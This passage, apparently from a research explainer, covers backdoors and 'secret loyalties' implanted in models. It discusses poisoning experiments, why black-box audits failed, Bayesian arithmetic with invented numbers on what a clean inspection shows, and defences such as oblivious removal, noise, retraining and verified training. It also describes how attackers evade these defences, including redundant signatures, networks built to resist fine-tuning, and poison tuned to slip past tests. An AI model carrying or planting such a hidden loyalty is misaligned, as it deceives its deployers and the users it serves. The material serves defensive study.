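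Knowing the politician's identity helped auditors a little. Direct questions then worked best, exposing the loyalty in 10% of responses from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the middle one. When auditors also knew the condition that triggered the behaviour, Petri elicited it in 40% to 50% of its conversations.

Even that last result is hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations without any loyalty training. A model that sides with one politician when pushed may just be easy to push. A fairer test substitutes other politicians' names. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the five simpler techniques produced the behaviour 18% of the time for the politician it was trained to favour and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. But running that comparison for every plausible politician and condition would be extremely expensive.

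Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poisoned conversations to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data by adding more ordinary ones, while keeping the amount of training on poisoned conversations about the same. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations. When the auditors knew who the politician was, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one response out of 30.

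Inspecting the data worked better. A language model rated how concerning it found 100 random training conversations from each mixture. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, as were three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. A person who read the top-rated conversations would have found the attack in each of these mixtures. In much more diluted data, a sample of 100 would probably contain no poison.

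The loyalty also took far more data to install than a simple backdoor. With the same fine-tuning method, after 896 examples the model answered a fixed phrase with a fixed declaration of love for the politician every time. The loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. This partly answers Souly and colleagues' open question about complex behaviours, though only for one loyalty and one training method.

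None of these audits looked inside the models, so their failure doesn't show that an auditor with access to the weights would also fail. Lamerton and Roger cite Anthropic's probes to suggest that white-box methods may succeed, and they invite others to test their models this way. But the probes' success with sleeper agents is limited evidence about loyalties, because a loyalty has no fixed trigger phrase, and honest models also recognise the condition that activates it.

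An honest model probably has a distinct internal state when a user expresses violent political views, because it needs to recognise such users to refuse them. An auditor who found that state in a suspect model would not have shown that the model is loyal to anyone. The auditor would have to show that the model reacts differently from an honest one, or reacts differently to one politician than to others.

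An auditor with the original Qwen model could tell that Lamerton and Roger's version had been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned it with thin tables of width 16, so subtracting the original weights would leave a difference that varies in at most 16 independent directions in each weight table, apart from rounding. This is a clear statistical trace of fine-tuning, but many harmless models have it too.

It is less certain whether she could work out what the fine-tuning was for. The undiluted training conversations had much in common, and Minder and colleagues found readable traces under that condition. However, the training also penalised the model for departing from its original outputs on ordinary chats, which may have suppressed any constant bias.

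The diluted models would probably be harder to audit. At the lowest fraction of poisoned data, they were trained on about 31 ordinary conversations for each poisoned one, whereas the trace that Minder and colleagues studied had almost disappeared at two to one. The additional ordinary training also moved the outputs on everyday chats about six times as far from the original model's, by the researchers' measure. An auditor comparing a diluted model with the original would therefore have to sort through more harmless changes to find the loyalty.

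## How much a clean inspection lowers the probability of an implant

An auditor whose inspection found no trace of an implant still needs to know how likely it is that the model has one. Two answers are easy to draw from the theorems, and both are wrong.

### Two inferences that fail

An implant that the theorems don't cover can still escape inspection. Each theorem gives conditions under which a backdoor stays hidden, and if an implant doesn't meet them, the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can find it. To be sure of finding it, the auditor would need a different theorem, showing that every implant of that kind leaves a trace that some practical test picks up. Kaneko's theorem doesn't show this, because it is about a defender who already has triggered examples. The models that Lamerton and Roger made loyal to a politician contained no cryptography, and black-box auditors who didn't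 know about the politician still found nothing.

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues support the claim that no efficient test catches every backdoor. This doesn't make inspection worthless, although they come close to inviting that conclusion when they write in their 2022 paper that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". A test that misses one kind of backdoor may catch the others, and if the others are more common, a clean result is real evidence against an implant. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls for more work on neutralising backdoors without identifying them, which is a good reason to add other defences while continuing to inspect.

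### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1% of models carry an implant, and that insiders planted 95% of these implants by poisoning and 5% by a cryptographic method. A test flags 90% of the poisoned models and 5% of all others. It does no better on the cryptographic implants than on clean models because they are undetectable. All these numbers are invented. For 100,000 models, they give:

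| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned implant | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Cryptographic implant | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| No implant | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |

About 94,200 models pass, and 142.5 of them have an implant. A clean result therefore lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.15%, or one in 660. A third of the missed implants are cryptographic. A flag raises the probability to only about 15%, so the company would have to investigate further before accusing anyone.

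If the test caught every poisoned implant, the 95 in the last column would become zero, but the 47.5 cryptographic ones would still pass. The probability of an implant after a clean result would then be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is the lowest that better detection of poisoning can make it.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of models with an implant divided by the number without. Let *c* be the cryptographic share of implants, *d* the rate at which the test catches poisoned ones, and *f* its false alarm rate. Then, after a clean result,

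new odds = old odds × [(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) + *c*].

With the numbers above, the bracket equals 0.15, so a clean result divides the odds of an implant by about 6.7, whatever they were before. Even a perfect test for poisoning would divide them by at most 1/*c*, which is 20 here.

The next table keeps everything else fixed and varies the 5% share.

| Cryptographic share of implants | Probability after a clean result | The same with a perfect test for poisoning | Cryptographic share of the remaining implants (original test) |
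|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.29% | 0.20% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 0.50% | 90% |

Which row applies depends on what one believes about the insider. Someone worried about a clerk with access to the training data will choose a row near the top, while someone who expects a state to recruit the engineer in charge of the random numbers will choose a lower one. Inspection can't show which row is right, because undetectable implants don't show up in its results.

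The share also depends on what the auditor can read. If she can only send queries, the clerk's random password is as well hidden from her as a signature backdoor, so she should count it with the undetectable implants even though it was planted by poisoning. She should also count poisoned examples that an insider has tuned to evade her test. *c* is therefore the share of implants that her test flags no more often than clean models, whatever the reason.

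Insiders may also change their methods when the test improves. Suppose the company replaces its 90% test with the perfect one, and a tenth of those who would have used poisoning switch to cryptography. There would then be 145 cryptographic implants, and the probability of an implant after a clean result would be about 0.15%, almost the same as with the 90% test. If those insiders gave up instead of switching, the company would get the full benefit of the better test.

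The quality of the test matters at least as much as the share. If the test caught only 10% of poisoned implants, a clean result would lower the probability from 1% to just 0.95%. For the secret loyalties that researchers have trained so far, the detection rate of black-box audits is closer to 10% than to 90%. Adding a second test helps if it makes different mistakes, but in practice an implant that escapes one test will often escape a similar one. If the second test were as good as the original 90% test and fully independent of it, two clean results would lower the probability to 0.06%, but nearly 10% of clean models would fail at least one of the tests.

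More computing power might lower the 0.05% floor if the hidden backdoors rely on a computational assumption. It would make little difference for the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, because even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting them. If that advantage were 0.03, the test would flag 8% of these backdoors instead of 5%, and the floor would fall only from 0.050% to 0.049%.

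### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To lower the probability of an implant below the floor, a company needs measures that work whether or not anyone finds the backdoor. The next table lists five of them and the installation channels they block.

| Measure | Poisoned labels or inputs | Tampered random numbers | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without detection | For simple tasks, with trusted examples | For simple tasks, with trusted examples | For simple tasks, with trusted examples |
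| Noise added to inputs | Only if the trigger is a small change | Only if the trigger is a small change | Only if the trigger is a small change |
| Further training | Sometimes | Open question | Sometimes, but not signature checks |
| Jointly generated random numbers | No | Yes | No |
| Verified training | No | Only if the check covers them | Yes, until training ends |

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the first measure to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user who wants 20 + 30 picks a random number, say 57. She asks the program for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, which are 77 and 73 in two-digit arithmetic,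 and then has it add those answers to get 50. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so if she repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even though she never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach can work for a machine-learning model if the right answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the ideal credit score is a linear function of five numerical fields, and that applications are spread evenly over all possible values. To score an applicant, the bank does the following:

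1. It picks a random application from the whole range.
2. It picks a second one on the straight line through the applicant's application and the first. It does this in such a way that the second, taken alone, is also spread evenly over the whole range.
3. It asks the suspect model to score both.
4. It extends the line through the two scores to the applicant's own position and reads off the score there.
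5. It repeats all this and takes the median.

Snoogle can have corrupted the scores of only a small share of applications, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy check. The two random applications are therefore very likely to get uncorrupted scores. The bank doesn't need the model's score for the applicant's own application, so a trigger in it has no effect.

This method loses precision because extending the line magnifies small errors. For *n* fields, the proof requires the suspect model to be 20*n* times as precise on almost all inputs as the bank needs the final score to be. With five fields and a tolerance of 5 points, the model's own scores must be accurate to within 0.05 points. Snoogle can also choose where in the 5-point margin the final score falls, so it could still decide the outcome for applicants that close to the cut-off. A refined version removes any consistent bias,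 provided that the errors in the true labels are not malicious. If the right answers follow a polynomial of degree *d* instead of a straight line, the loss of precision grows roughly as (*nd*²)^*d*. Growth of about this kind is provably unavoidable when the defender has only the suspect model to query.

A second method produces a new model for tasks with yes-or-no inputs, such as a questionnaire. It queries the suspect model to find out which combinations of answers matter, then uses trusted examples to estimate how much each one matters. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of combinations, so the attacker can't influence the result. But the required accuracy is high. If the correct outputs follow a decision tree of three questions, the guarantee holds only if the suspect model is wrong on no more than about one questionnaire in 2,300.

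These methods cover more than backdoors with keys. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count any maliciously chosen accurate model as backdoored, such as one that always favours people on a secret list. The attacker may also choose which input to exploit, whereas the trigger is random in the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed.

Security depends on the task's right answers having the assumed structure and on the attacker not controlling them. If the clerk has poisoned the records that the bank treats as trusted, the bank will be cleaning the model towards the clerk's altered answers. The bank needs at least some records that the clerk couldn't have altered.

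Removing an implant is also only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. A bank that uses only five fields could fit its own formula to a modest number of trusted records. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Feldman to show that no method of this kind can beat fresh training on every distribution of data. If the right answers have no structure, the model's answers to some questions don't help with others. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data. Nothing suggests that the right answer to a prompt is close to a low-degree polynomial, so the method doesn't yet help with language models.

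### Noise and further training

Adding noise to inputs and averaging the answers takes much less computation. In the 2022 analysis, a fixed number of queries per input is enough, and the averaged model gives nearly equal outputs for inputs that differ by much less than the noise. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, which depends on the right answers changing smoothly from one input to the next, but the owner can measure accuracy directly.

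The two papers reach different conclusions about this kind of defence because they consider different attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues present it in 2022 as a way to neutralise backdoors, though they warn that it gives no absolute immunity. The 2024 paper, which has two of the same authors, calls a similar technique ineffective against malicious backdoors. Noise stops Snoogle from turning a refusal into an approval by changing the last digits of the amount. But if Snoogle has corrupted the answers for a favoured applicant and for every application close to hers, all the noisy copies get the wrong answer, and so does their average. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers in this way by poisoning the data of an honest training program.

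Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker who expects the noise can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the original from a damaged copy. The model still detects the signature as long as the noise is much smaller than the change the trigger makes.

Choi and Wu describe a defence that overwrites part of the input. It would also stop the clerk's password if the bank replaced the reference number on every application with a new random one before the model read it. To use this defence, the bank has to know that the reference number has no bearing on whether a customer can repay a loan.

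Further training is another common precaution, but signature checks usually survive it, and an attacker can rebuild a whole network so that gradient descent changes nothing. For networks of simple on-off units, the rebuilt version consists of three copies and a final unit that takes a majority vote, so changing a weight in one copy doesn't change the output.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well an attacker could make their white-box backdoors survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports mixed results from fine-tuning against its backdoors and warns against relying on fine-tuning alone.

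Training a fresh network on the suspect model's answers, as in the defence by Christiano and colleagues, should work better against backdoors triggered by a signature, because no ordinary input contains a valid one. But the company would have to trust whoever trained the new network.

### Controlling the random numbers and the training run

Publicly generated random numbers prevent an insider from using the random numbers to plant the white-box backdoors of 2022 or those of Bogdanov and colleagues. This is the clearest case for prevention, since inspecting the finished model is nearly useless against these backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues list a coin-flipping protocol run by several servers among their remedies. In a simple version, each server picks a random string and publishes a sealed commitment to it, which prevents the server from changing the string later. The servers then reveal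 their strings and combine them into one seed, which is random as long as at least one server was honest. The rules must also cover a server whose operator dislikes the result and refuses to reveal its string. The company should finalize its training code before the seed is generated, so that an insider can't adapt the code to a known seed.

Random numbers from an honest source don't help if the insider changes something else during training. Verified training is meant to rule that out. In the strongest form, the trainer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, and the customer can check the proof with little computation. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the method covers only a provider that supplies only computing power. If the provider also designs the training,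 the customer has no independent program to check the training against. A similar problem arises inside an AI company when the insider helps write the training code.

Schemes that use less computation repeat parts of the training instead of proving all of it. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks individual training steps of a language model against an agreed recipe. Honest runs differ slightly, so the auditor does her own randomised runs, measures how far apart the results are, and sets the alarm threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. At the 99th percentile, about one honest step in a hundred would set off the alarm. The scheme assumes that the trainer starts planting the backdoor in the first step, but an insider might start later.

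*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) also relies on repeating training to check it, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) is more recent work on verified training. Such schemes need to be tested by people trying to break them. Nicolas Papernot and other researchers proposed one, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper titled "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think". *OVIG* (2026), which presents a newer approach, cites the 2023 paper.

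Verifying that a model was trained faithfully on the agreed data can't remove poison from those data, so the model can still learn a backdoor from them. Verification also covers only training, so the company must check that the weights it deploys match a fingerprint of the verified weights.

In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 50 cryptographic implants that no test can find depend on tampered random numbers and 20 on edited weights. If the company generated its random numbers jointly and the 30 insiders who would have tampered with them gave up, the probability of an implant in a model that passed a perfect test for poisoning would fall from 0.05% to 0.02%. If all 30 edited the weights instead, the probability would stay at 0.05% until the company protected the weights as well.
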